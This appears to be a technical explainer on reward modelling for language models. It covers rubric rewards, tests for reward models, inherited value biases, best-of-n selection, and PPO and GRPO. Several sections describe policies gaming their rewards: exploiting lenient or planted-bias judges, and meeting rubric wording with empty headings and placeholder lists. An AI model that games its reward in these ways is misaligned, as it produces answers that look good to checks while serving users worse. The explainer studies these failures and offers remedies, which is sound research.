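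Viswanathan and colleagues compared rubrics with scalar reward models. They had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 score pairs of answers from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B against a checklist for each prompt. Where possible, a program also checked requirements such as the use of a keyword. They then trained the 7B model on the higher- and lower-scoring answer in each pair, using a direct preference method. Training with checklists raised the average on IFEval, where programs check whether answers follow instructions, from 77.3 to 78.6, whereas training with two scalar reward models lowered it to 76.0. On InFoBench, which also tests detailed instructions, training with checklists gave a score of 84.1, compared with 82.0 and 83.5 for the scalar models.

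The results for ordinary conversation do not support the paper's title. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same starting policy and added STEP-GRM. These are the win rates, in per cent:

| Source of the preferences | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 51.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Skywork scalar reward model | 55.1 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
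| Checklists | 54.6 | 36.2 | 37.1 |
| STEP-GRM, 8 billion parameters | 56.6 | 47.7 | 42.1 |

The scalar model beat the checklists on both tests. Correcting for length cuts its lead on AlpacaEval from 8.6 points to 4.4. STEP-GRM did best, but after the correction it led the scalar model by only 0.6 points, too small a difference to establish that written assessments train better policies.

Their accuracy at picking the better answer is similarly mixed. STEP-GRM scored 75.7% on RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model, against 67.3% for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model. On RewardBench, the Skywork model scored higher, with 93.8% against 87.2%. Chen and colleagues did not include the much stronger Skywork-Reward-V2 in these accuracy tests.

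### Mistaken and biased judges

A policy can raise its reward by finding answers that the judge wrongly accepts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on medical and science rubrics, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). They checked the results with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, about 10% of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts and 20% of its science verdicts marked a criterion as met when most of the panel marked it as failed.

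Training made this worse. At regular checkpoints, the team examined the criteria that the weak judge had newly marked as met. The share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

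Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge passed an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, if a criterion required both a correction and an explanation, a lenient judge might pass an answer for the correction alone. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. Splitting compound criteria should help with the first kind.

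Judges can also favour features unrelated to the task. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing or self-praise. Their 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments. In the instruction-following experiments, it began exploiting favoured words at about step 116 but self-praise only at about step 478. It began exploiting a bonus sooner when the feature already tended to occur in good answers.

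The model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. Because the researchers deliberately introduced these biases, the experiments show how a policy exploits a judge but not how often this happens with ordinary judges.

A stronger judge is the most direct remedy, but it can cost 20 times as much per token. A cheaper precaution is to stop training in time. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable the policy found those answers without the rubric. This difference estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it, and it shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric unprompted. In training with the weak judge, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in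 the panel's score, while the judge's score kept rising almost to the end.

Developers can also give the judge less to decide. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a program to score any criterion that has a checkable answer. A language model extracts the relevant value from the policy's answer, and the program compares it with the correct value. The extracting model does not receive the correct value, because it might copy it. Yu and colleagues also train the judge to match the median verdict of several stronger models.

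The method was tested on questions about images with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. For each of three training datasets, the average score over 15 benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with rewards that checked only the final answer. The comparison did not include a scalar reward model, and many open-ended tasks have few criteria that a program can check.

### Criteria that miss what matters

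Even a perfect judge cannot penalise a fault that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model's answers to medical prompts before and after training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

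About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors or content it should avoid. This imbalance is a plausible cause of the decline, though the team did not test it by changing the rubrics. It is much easier to list the facts that belong in an answer about the Great Wall than all the ways it could be wrong or tedious.

Early on, Viswanathan and colleagues found that their policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. They added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly, without excessive or irrelevant material, and gave it the maximum weight. Such a general requirement can discourage padding but does little to catch specific factual errors.

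Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, look for missing criteria before training. One model writes bad answers that the rubric may overlook, and another, which cannot see the rubric, looks for their faults. The system turns those faults into new criteria, then removes any criteria that weak or evasive answers can meet, or that a weaker model's answers meet clearly more often than a stronger model's. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 trained with these rubrics scored 4.5% higher on HealthBench than one trained with rubrics from the best competing generator. *RubricArmor* (2026) also repairs rubrics before training. Neither approach can anticipate every fault that will emerge later, so developers still need to check the policy's answers during training without using the rubric.

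### Easy criteria and their weights

Adding criteria can also make scoring worse. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the correct answer is "Canberra". An answer that says this fails two style criteria and scores lower than a wrong answer that meets them. To decide whether a criterion is necessary, they have a model write the best answer it can without meeting the criterion, then edit that answer to meet it. They keep the criterion only if the edit improves the answer and if another good answer gets worse when the content that meets the criterion is removed.

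A minimum standard enforces the most important criteria more directly. Yu and colleagues give an answer no reward if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. If correcting the pupil's mistake is essential, B's reward falls from 0.3 to 0, and its brevity no longer makes up for the false claim. The judge's accuracy on essential criteria then matters even more, because one wrong verdict can remove the whole reward.

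Weights can also change during training. Shen and colleagues give more weight to criteria on which the current answers differ, and less to those that produce nearly the same ranking as another criterion. Their average score was 63.0 with these adjustments and 60.2 with the original weights. The method assumes that differences between answers reflect quality, but a policy that has begun to exploit a criterion can also produce differences.

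### Meeting only the wording

Many rubrics include a criterion such as "is well organised", which a policy can meet every time by opening its answers with a bulleted summary. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade them regularly on unfamiliar prompts. For the 8-billion-parameter model on medical prompts, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. Over-optimisation of learned reward models follows the same pattern. Late in training, the policy's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

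Their remedy is to leave out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. Each step scores all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their rewards comparable. Leaving out about half the criteria raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Leaving out 60% did slightly worse than using the full rubric.

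Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Removing them as a group raises that to 50%, which further improved results in both subjects and at every model size. POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria that distinguish between the current answers, did worse than no intervention. Shen and colleagues also found POW3R weaker than ordinary rubric training, so their own gain probably depends on more than favouring informative criteria.

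Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Peak scores were close to those from ordinary training, and in science the 8-billion-parameter policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. A developer who can occasionally check the policy with a stronger judge could get much of the benefit by stopping training near the peak.

### When to use a rubric

A rubric is most useful when someone who knows the subject can state in advance what a good answer needs, and a judge or program can check it reliably. This is true of requests with many explicit constraints, medical questions with trustworthy reference answers, and the pupil's factual mistake. An essential criterion can rule out B even if many raters would have chosen it, and developers can add that criterion without collecting any comparisons.

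Comparisons work better than rubrics when people can recognise a good answer but cannot easily list what makes it good, as with humour, tone or the amount of explanation that suits a child. The checklists' weaker results in ordinary conversation are consistent with this. Someone writing a rubric for the pupil would have to guess how much brevity matters, whereas raters show how much it matters by choosing between A and C. A rubric also applies the same weights to everyone, so it does not record that some pupils wanted the longer answer.

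Developers can combine written criteria with a reward model trained on comparisons, for instance by using a few essential criteria to exclude unacceptable answers and the reward model to rank the rest. The available evidence is for a different combination. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which using automatic checks for problems with known answers and rubrics for open-ended questions did better than using either alone.

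## Testing a reward model before training against it

Testing a reward model takes much less computation than training a policy against it, so developers can afford several checks first.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The first check measures the reward model's accuracy on comparisons the developer kept out of training. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer the rater preferred. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and disagreement between raters keeps the best possible accuracy well below 100%.

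High accuracy on held-out comparisons does not prove that a reward model has learned to recognise good answers. Raters' choices partly follow surface features, so a model can also raise its accuracy by learning those features. Oprea and Bâra trained ten models on Anthropic's comparisons and measured their ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. None reached 0.74 from the text alone. Adding four simple measurements (length, toxicity, whether the answer was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt) raised the best result to 0.84.

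Held-out comparisons also share the faults of the training data. For *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on votes from the public site Arena, whose users tend to vote against refusals. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%, the model picked the right answer 8.9% of the time. Testing it on held-out Arena votes would not have exposed the problem, since they would have contained the same preference.

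Finally, the answers in the test may differ from those the reward model will score. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a public dataset of answers from other models. It ranked 76% of pairs from that dataset correctly, but only 59% of pairs from the policy it was meant to train. The second figure matters more for reinforcement learning, where all the answers come from the policy.

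### Public benchmarks

*RewardBench* (2024) tested reward models on pairs of answers in chat, reasoning and safety, and the best models soon scored above 90%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are requests that people really sent to AI models and that other tests had not used. Most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the expected score from guessing to 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version.

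The table gives the scores, in per cent, of the best model in their comparison, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2:

| Category | The right answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Contains no factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | Reaches the correct result | 77.6 |
| Safety | Refuses or complies as it should | 96.7 |
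| Focus | Stays on the question | 98.4 |
| Ties | Is any one of several correct answers | 81.2 |

The last category contains requests such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct colour above every wrong answer and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct colours. A reward model that scored "red" far above "green" would train the policy to output "red" every time.

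Skywork's average of 84.1 was still close to the top a year later. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 85.0 for a judge model that is built on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and follows written evaluation procedures. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is factually or logically correct, that judge scored 82.1 and Skywork 80.0. A 122-billion-parameter version scored higher on JudgeBench (85.2) but lower on RewardBench 2 (82.9). For a developer with a particular purpose, the category scores are more useful than the average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, averaged 79.5 on RewardBench 2 but scored 89.8 in mathematics.

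These scores predict a reward model's usefulness better for some uses than for others. Malik and colleagues first tested best-of-n selection, which means sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from the same policy on seven sets of tasks. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

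The score was much less informative for reinforcement learning, where the team could use it to identify poor reward models but not to rank the decent ones. They trained policies against 17 reward models, starting from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, close to the 60.3 that a direct preference method had achieved with the same data.

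Some reward models with high scores barely helped. This happened mainly when the reward model and the policy started from different models, even closely related ones such as Llama's own instruction-tuned model and Tülu's fine-tuned model, which both descend from the same pretrained Llama. Training the reward model on different prompts from those used for the policy also hurt. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own starting model. The benchmark is also useful for comparing recipes. Eight of their 18 best reward models were trained for two passes over the data instead of the usual one.

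Other benchmarks have also predicted training results poorly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to give worse results after training. *UXBench Pro* (2026) cites a test across 49 kinds of real use in which reward models' accuracy on pairs of responses correlated only weakly with the quality of the resulting policy. Malik and colleagues suspect that developers may have tuned their models to the first RewardBench, because scores on the two versions agreed less closely for other developers' models than for Malik and colleagues' own.

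### Why an accurate model can train slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. Razin and colleagues measure these distances with the *reward variance*, taken over the answers that the policy actually gives:

Variance = Σ policy(y) × (r(y) − average reward)²

Under the original policy, the pupil's fitted scores (0.49 for C, 0 for A and −0.41 for B) give an average reward of −0.024 and a variance of 0.097. Suppose a second reward model scores C at 0.02, A at 0.01, B at 0 and gibberish at −3. It ranks the three answers in the same order, so it is equally accurate. But the policy almost never writes gibberish, and the variance over the answers it writes is only about 0.00005.

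If each answer is treated as a single unit, reinforcement learning changes the raw number behind its probability in proportion to

policy(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

For the false sentence, B, this is 0.3 × (−0.405 + 0.024), or −0.114, with the first reward model. With the second, it is 0.3 × (0 − 0.009), or −0.0027, which is about 42 times weaker. Standardizing the scores might not help, because gibberish in the sample used to set the scale would still leave the scores for A, B and C close together.

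Razin and colleagues prove that low variance makes training slow however accurate the reward model is. The minimum time to raise the reward by a given amount scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold fall in variance makes this minimum ten times longer. They also prove that training against a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training against one that gets nearly every pair wrong can be fast if it scores one truly good answer far above the rest. The second proof assumes that training can adjust each answer's probability separately and calculate every change exactly, which is impossible with a real language model.

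They therefore ran experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using an existing reward model as the gold reward, meaning the score they treated as the truth. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of prompts whose comparisons used the policy's own answers. They made another by squeezing the gold scores together without changing their order. All the rewards were on the same scale. These are the results for three of the five, the squeezed model and the gold reward:

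| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward could raise the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. But the learned rewards stopped helping sooner and could eventually make the policy worse.

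After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was highest, at 0.94. The negative correlation does not mean that accuracy is harmful, because the researchers compared only a handful of rewards and had designed one to be accurate but slow.

High variance alone does not make a good reward model either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained against it gained the most on its own reward, but their gold reward did not rise correspondingly. The best reward model also differed between policies, so no single ranking of the reward models could have identified the best one for every policy.

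Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. This probably helps explain why RewardBench 2 predicted best-of-n results much better than training results. Before reinforcement learning, a developer can sample perhaps ten answers to each training prompt and check how far apart their scores are. If the scores are too close, training the reward model on comparisons between the policy's own answers should help. In the table, a mixture of both kinds of comparison kept most of the variance and nearly all of the accuracy on other models' answers.

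### Pairs that differ in one feature

A developer can find out what affects a reward model's score by changing only one feature of an answer and seeing how the score changes. RM-Bench does this for length and formatting. Each of its 1,327 prompts has a correct and an incorrect answer, both written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine pairs per prompt. The correct answer is more elaborate in the easy pairs, the styles match in the normal pairs, and the incorrect answer is more elaborate in the hard pairs.

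*Patterning in Practice* (2026) collects the results for a range of models, in per cent:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Nemotron-Reward, 340 billion | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3, 8 billion | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |

If style had no effect, the three columns would be about equal. The first model does worse than guessing on the hard pairs, which you can't see from its average of 67.6. Even the last model scores 22 points lower on hard pairs than on easy ones. *Patterning in Practice* also tests a way to reduce the bias by changing the training data. For a reward model built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 52.6% on hard pairs and fell from 87.6% to 82.0% on easy pairs. Some of that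 drop is expected, because style had been helping the model on easy pairs.

Developers can build similar pairs for confidence and agreement. To test confidence, they can write a firm and a hesitant version of both the correct answer and the false one. If the reward model scores the firm version higher by the same margin for both answers, it is rewarding tone without regard to accuracy. The firm and hesitant versions should be the same length, since a hedge such as "as far as I know" also makes an answer longer.

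Testing whether a reward model favours agreement needs a different design, in which the answers stay the same and the prompt changes. For example, one pupil says that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and another asks whether it is. Scores for different prompts may not be comparable, so the developer should compare answer A's lead over answer B under each prompt. Suppose this lead is 1.5 when the pupil asks and 0.41 when the pupil states the belief. The predicted chance that A beats B then falls from 82% to 60%, although the facts have not changed.

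### Reading preferences out in words

Controlled pairs can test only the features that someone thought of. Movva and colleagues look for unexpected ones in the comparisons themselves.

1. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's list from the other's. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then describes each difference using about four of 32 learned features.
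2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. Another model checks the description against 300 other pairs, and the team discards descriptions that fail.
3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

On Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, while headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19. In Anthropic's comparisons, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered the win rate by 14 points. A reward model trained on those comparisons could learn to penalise honest doubt, which makes it a good feature to test with controlled pairs, where two answers differ only in whether they express it.

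In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points, even though 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The team read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. Raters may have disliked the digression rather than the subject, but a reward model could learn to penalise the subject even when it is relevant.

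The descriptions can also help repair the data. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. After retraining, the reward model's safety score rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss in other categories.

On average, the features recover about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's advantage over guessing, so they miss much of what it learns. The team also excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The method describes the raters' choices, which a reward model may not copy exactly. A developer could run the same regression on the reward model's choices to see where they differ from the raters'.

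Another approach builds the autoencoder into the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes such a model. GPT-4o labelled its internal features, one of which responds to ethical considerations such as privacy. In Malik and colleagues' comparison, a 4-billion-parameter version scored 73.8 on RewardBench 2, about the same as an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Skywork model.

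In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) use a language model to list reasons people might have for choosing each of two options, condense them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, and judge where each option falls on each dimension. The researchers then find the direction in the embeddings that corresponds to each dimension. They can then summarise a person's choices in sentences such as "You prioritize moral integrity", which the person can correct.

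About 900 people took part in the test, half choosing between actions in moral dilemmas and half choosing between films. After 20 choices, a model restricted to the named dimensions predicted a person's other choices better than one restricted to the same number of random dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Letting people keep or remove the model's statements added another 4.5 points for dilemmas but nothing for films. The participants choosing films still clearly preferred the summaries that included their corrections, so a description of someone's preferences can be convincing without improving predictions.

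The method is less developed for language model answers. The team analysed these without a human study, and fifteen dimensions, including conciseness, structure and emotional resonance, covered only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with 15% to 17% in the other three subjects.

### Values inherited from the starting model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it was built on, rather than from the comparisons it was trained on. The paper follows a 2025 study in which largely the same team had reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest,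 although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

For the new study, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models with 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They scored words from two lists that psychologists use to measure values in text. The first list covers *agency*, meaning individual goals and achievement ("success", "skills"), and *communion*, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends").

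When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, which suggests that the models were responding to the words' meaning and not just favouring certain words. The differences were medium-sized. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words, while those for Llama-based models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

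The second list covers five moral concerns. In response to prompts about the best thing, Llama-based models favoured words about authority and fairness, while Gemma-based models favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the difference in care clearly reversed for prompts about the worst thing, so the evidence for the other four differences is weaker.

To find the source of the difference, the team compared the probabilities that the underlying language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers. Both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions with only pretraining showed the same split as the reward models.

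They also searched the whole shared vocabulary for the largest differences between the two instruction-tuned models. Simply taking the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities gives large values for junk that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average probability:

Score = ½(g + l) × ln(l/g)

where g is Gemma's probability for a token and l is Llama's. A word with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 scores 0.63. A junk token with probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁹ has a much larger ratio, but its score is almost zero. Out of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score. "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

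Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the two small instruction-tuned models, using the same data and settings for both. On 77,000 Skywork comparisons, the gap in values was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stayed much the same. They repeated the experiment with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but more data narrowed the gap, and about 100,000 comparisons largely removed it.

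That figure does not apply to every reward model. One built on Qwen2.5 favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's, and after about 100,000 comparisons its gap from the other two had not closed. Two public reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Gemma, still differed markedly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method deliberately preserved more of the original language model.

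The experiments show convincingly that the difference existed before preference training, but they don't identify which pretraining data or design choices caused it. One-word answers to abstract questions are also far from ordinary use, though the 2025 study found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens. Christian and colleagues expect policies trained on these reward models to pick up the bias, but they measured only the reward models' scores.

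The finding complicates Malik and colleagues' advice to build the reward model and the policy from the same starting model, because a reward model that inherited the same values as the policy is unlikely to correct them. Developers can look for such values with little extra work by scoring the same answers with a second reward model from a different family, since the two will sometimes give different scores even when trained on the same comparisons.

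### When not to use a reward model

Researchers have not established exact cut-offs for these tests. Even so, a developer should repair or replace a reward model before training against it if any of the following is true:

- It predicts held-out choices no better than a rule that always picks the longer answer.
- It does little better than guessing on pairs of answers from the current policy, whatever its benchmark score.
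- It scores below chance in a category that matters for the assistant, as the Arena model did on safety.
- It gives nearly the same score to all the policy's usual answers on most training prompts, and the developer plans to use reinforcement learning.
- It usually prefers an elaborate wrong answer to a short correct one.
- It stops preferring the correct answer when the user states a false belief.
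- It has a strong preference that nobody intended, and controlled pairs confirm it.

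## Raising the reward: best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning

### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection is the simplest way to use a finished reward model and needs no further training. For each request, a program samples n answers from the reference model, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. For the pupil's request, the fitted scores are about 0.5 for C (the long correction), 0 for A (the short correction) and −0.4 for B (the false sentence). The pupil gets C if at least one of the n samples is C, which has probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ, and gets B only if every sample is B, which has probability 0.3ⁿ.

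| n | A | B | C | KL (nats) | log n − (n−1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 1.46 | 1.84 |

Researchers usually estimate the KL divergence with the formula in the last column. To see where it comes from, place all the possible answers along a line from 0 to 1 in order of score, and give each a stretch as long as its probability. Sampling an answer is then the same as picking a random point on the line. The highest of n random points has a density of n uⁿ⁻¹ at position u, compared with 1 for a single point, so

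KL = ∫ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n−1)/n

For n = 16, this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats.

The formula is an upper bound because it measures the shift in points, whereas the policy is a distribution over answers. Every point from 0.8 to 1 corresponds to the same answer, C. Best-of-n favours the points nearest 1, and the formula includes this shift even when the answer stays the same. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula never underestimates the KL divergence and can overestimate it without limit. The pupil's KL cannot exceed ln(1/0.2), or 1.61, however many samples the program draws.

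They also show that the error is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability of the most likely answer. The formula is therefore accurate for long answers, where any exact wording is very unlikely. In their tests with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, it was loose even at about 20 samples for a question such as "What is the capital of France?"

Beirami and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how often best-of-n can beat the reference model. Best-of-n picks from n of the reference model's answers, and its pick is compared with one more answer from that model. Each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to score highest, so best-of-n wins at most n/(n+1) of the time, or 94% for n = 16. Ties lower this, and the pupil's figure is 89%. A win here means a higher score from the reward model used for selection, so these figures don't show that people would prefer the answers.

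The main disadvantage is the extra computation, since best-of-16 generates and scores 16 answers for every request for as long as the product is in use. The returns also diminish quickly, because KL grows only with the logarithm of n. If the best answer has a probability of one in 10,000, it takes about 10,000 samples to have a good chance of finding it. Even so, Lambert notes that the more expensive tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on each answer, often use related techniques.

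A variant of best-of-n keeps sampling until an answer's score passes a threshold. If a fraction w of answers pass, this takes 1/w samples on average, the KL divergence is ln(1/w), and the win rate is 1 − w/2. Setting w to 0.16 gives about the same KL divergence as best-of-16 with about six samples on average, but the win rate is 92% instead of 94%. The variant suits a developer who mainly wants to save computation, but best-of-n gives more reward for the same KL divergence.

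### Fine-tuning on the selected answers

Developers can also fine-tune the model on the answers that best-of-n selects, as Meta did for Llama 2, so that it then needs to write only one answer per request. This method is called rejection sampling, and it uses the ordinary fine-tuning loss.

In the pupil example, fine-tuning perfectly on best-of-4 selections would give a model that answers C 59% of the time. Repeating the procedure with the new model would raise this to 97%, the same as with best-of-16, because choosing the best of four answers that were each the best of four is equivalent to choosing the best of sixteen. The two rounds use only eight samples per prompt. Real fine-tuning copies its data imperfectly, so each round would probably achieve somewhat less.

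Lambert reports that successful implementations have sampled 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, at temperatures of 0.7 to 1.0. Developers usually keep the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. They could instead keep the highest-scoring answers in the whole batch, but this can leave some prompts out. In his example with five prompts and four answers to each, the top five answers include two to one prompt and none to another. Selecting across the batch also requires scores to be comparable between prompts, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not ensure.

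Rejection sampling trains the model only on the winning responses. When C wins, the model learns to write C but learns nothing directly about B, so the limitation of demonstrations described earlier still applies. Reinforcement learning also uses the low scores.

### The objective and a single update

Reinforcement learning from a reward model tries to find the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

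averaged over the training prompts. It approaches this policy through many small updates, each with four steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt in a batch. Suppose it answers the pupil with A, A, B and C.
2. The reward model scores them 0, 0, −0.4 and 0.5.
3. The program subtracts a baseline, which is an estimate of the score to expect for this prompt. With the group's mean of 0.025 as the baseline, the results are −0.025, −0.025, −0.425 and 0.475. Researchers call these numbers *advantages*.
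4. The program adjusts the parameters to make each answer more or less probable in proportion to its advantage. C becomes more probable, B becomes less probable and A hardly changes.

The baseline matters because the zero of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. Without a baseline, adding 10 to every score would push the model strongly towards every sampled answer, including B. Those pushes would cancel out over enough samples, but chance would largely determine the effect of any single batch.

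The KL penalty has no effect on the first update because the policy still matches the reference model. After that, the penalty subtracts β × ln[policy(y)/reference(y)] from the reward for each answer y, which lowers the reward if the answer has become more likely than it was under the reference model and raises it if the answer has become less likely.

### PPO and GRPO

The two best-known algorithms differ mainly in the baseline. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, learns its baseline with a *value function*. This is usually another copy of the language model, trained to predict at each token how much reward the finished answer will earn. Before the answer to the pupil begins, a good value function would predict the policy's average reward, −0.02. If the first few tokens make it clear that the answer will be C, the prediction rises to 0.5. The early tokens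 therefore have an advantage of 0.52, and the later ones have an advantage near zero because they no longer change the predicted reward.

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), from the company DeepSeek, uses the mean score of the group as the baseline, as in the four steps above, instead of a value function. It gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Omitting the value function saves the memory that another large model would need, and Lambert points out that researchers have not established how best to train a value function from a language model. However, GRPO needs several answers to each prompt and does not identify which part of an answer earned the reward.

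Both algorithms restrict the size of each step in the same way. Generating answers is expensive, so developers often make several updates with one batch. For each token, the program tracks ρ, the current probability divided by the probability when the policy wrote the answer, and maximises

min[ ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage ]

where "clip" keeps ρ within the given range. With ε = 0.2, a token that had a probability of 0.20 and a positive advantage stops receiving a push once its probability passes 0.24. If other updates have made the token less probable instead, it still gets the full push upwards. Clipping restrains the changes from one batch, and the KL penalty restrains the total distance from the reference model. PPO usually subtracts that penalty from the reward token by token, whereas GRPO usually adds it to the loss as a separate term.

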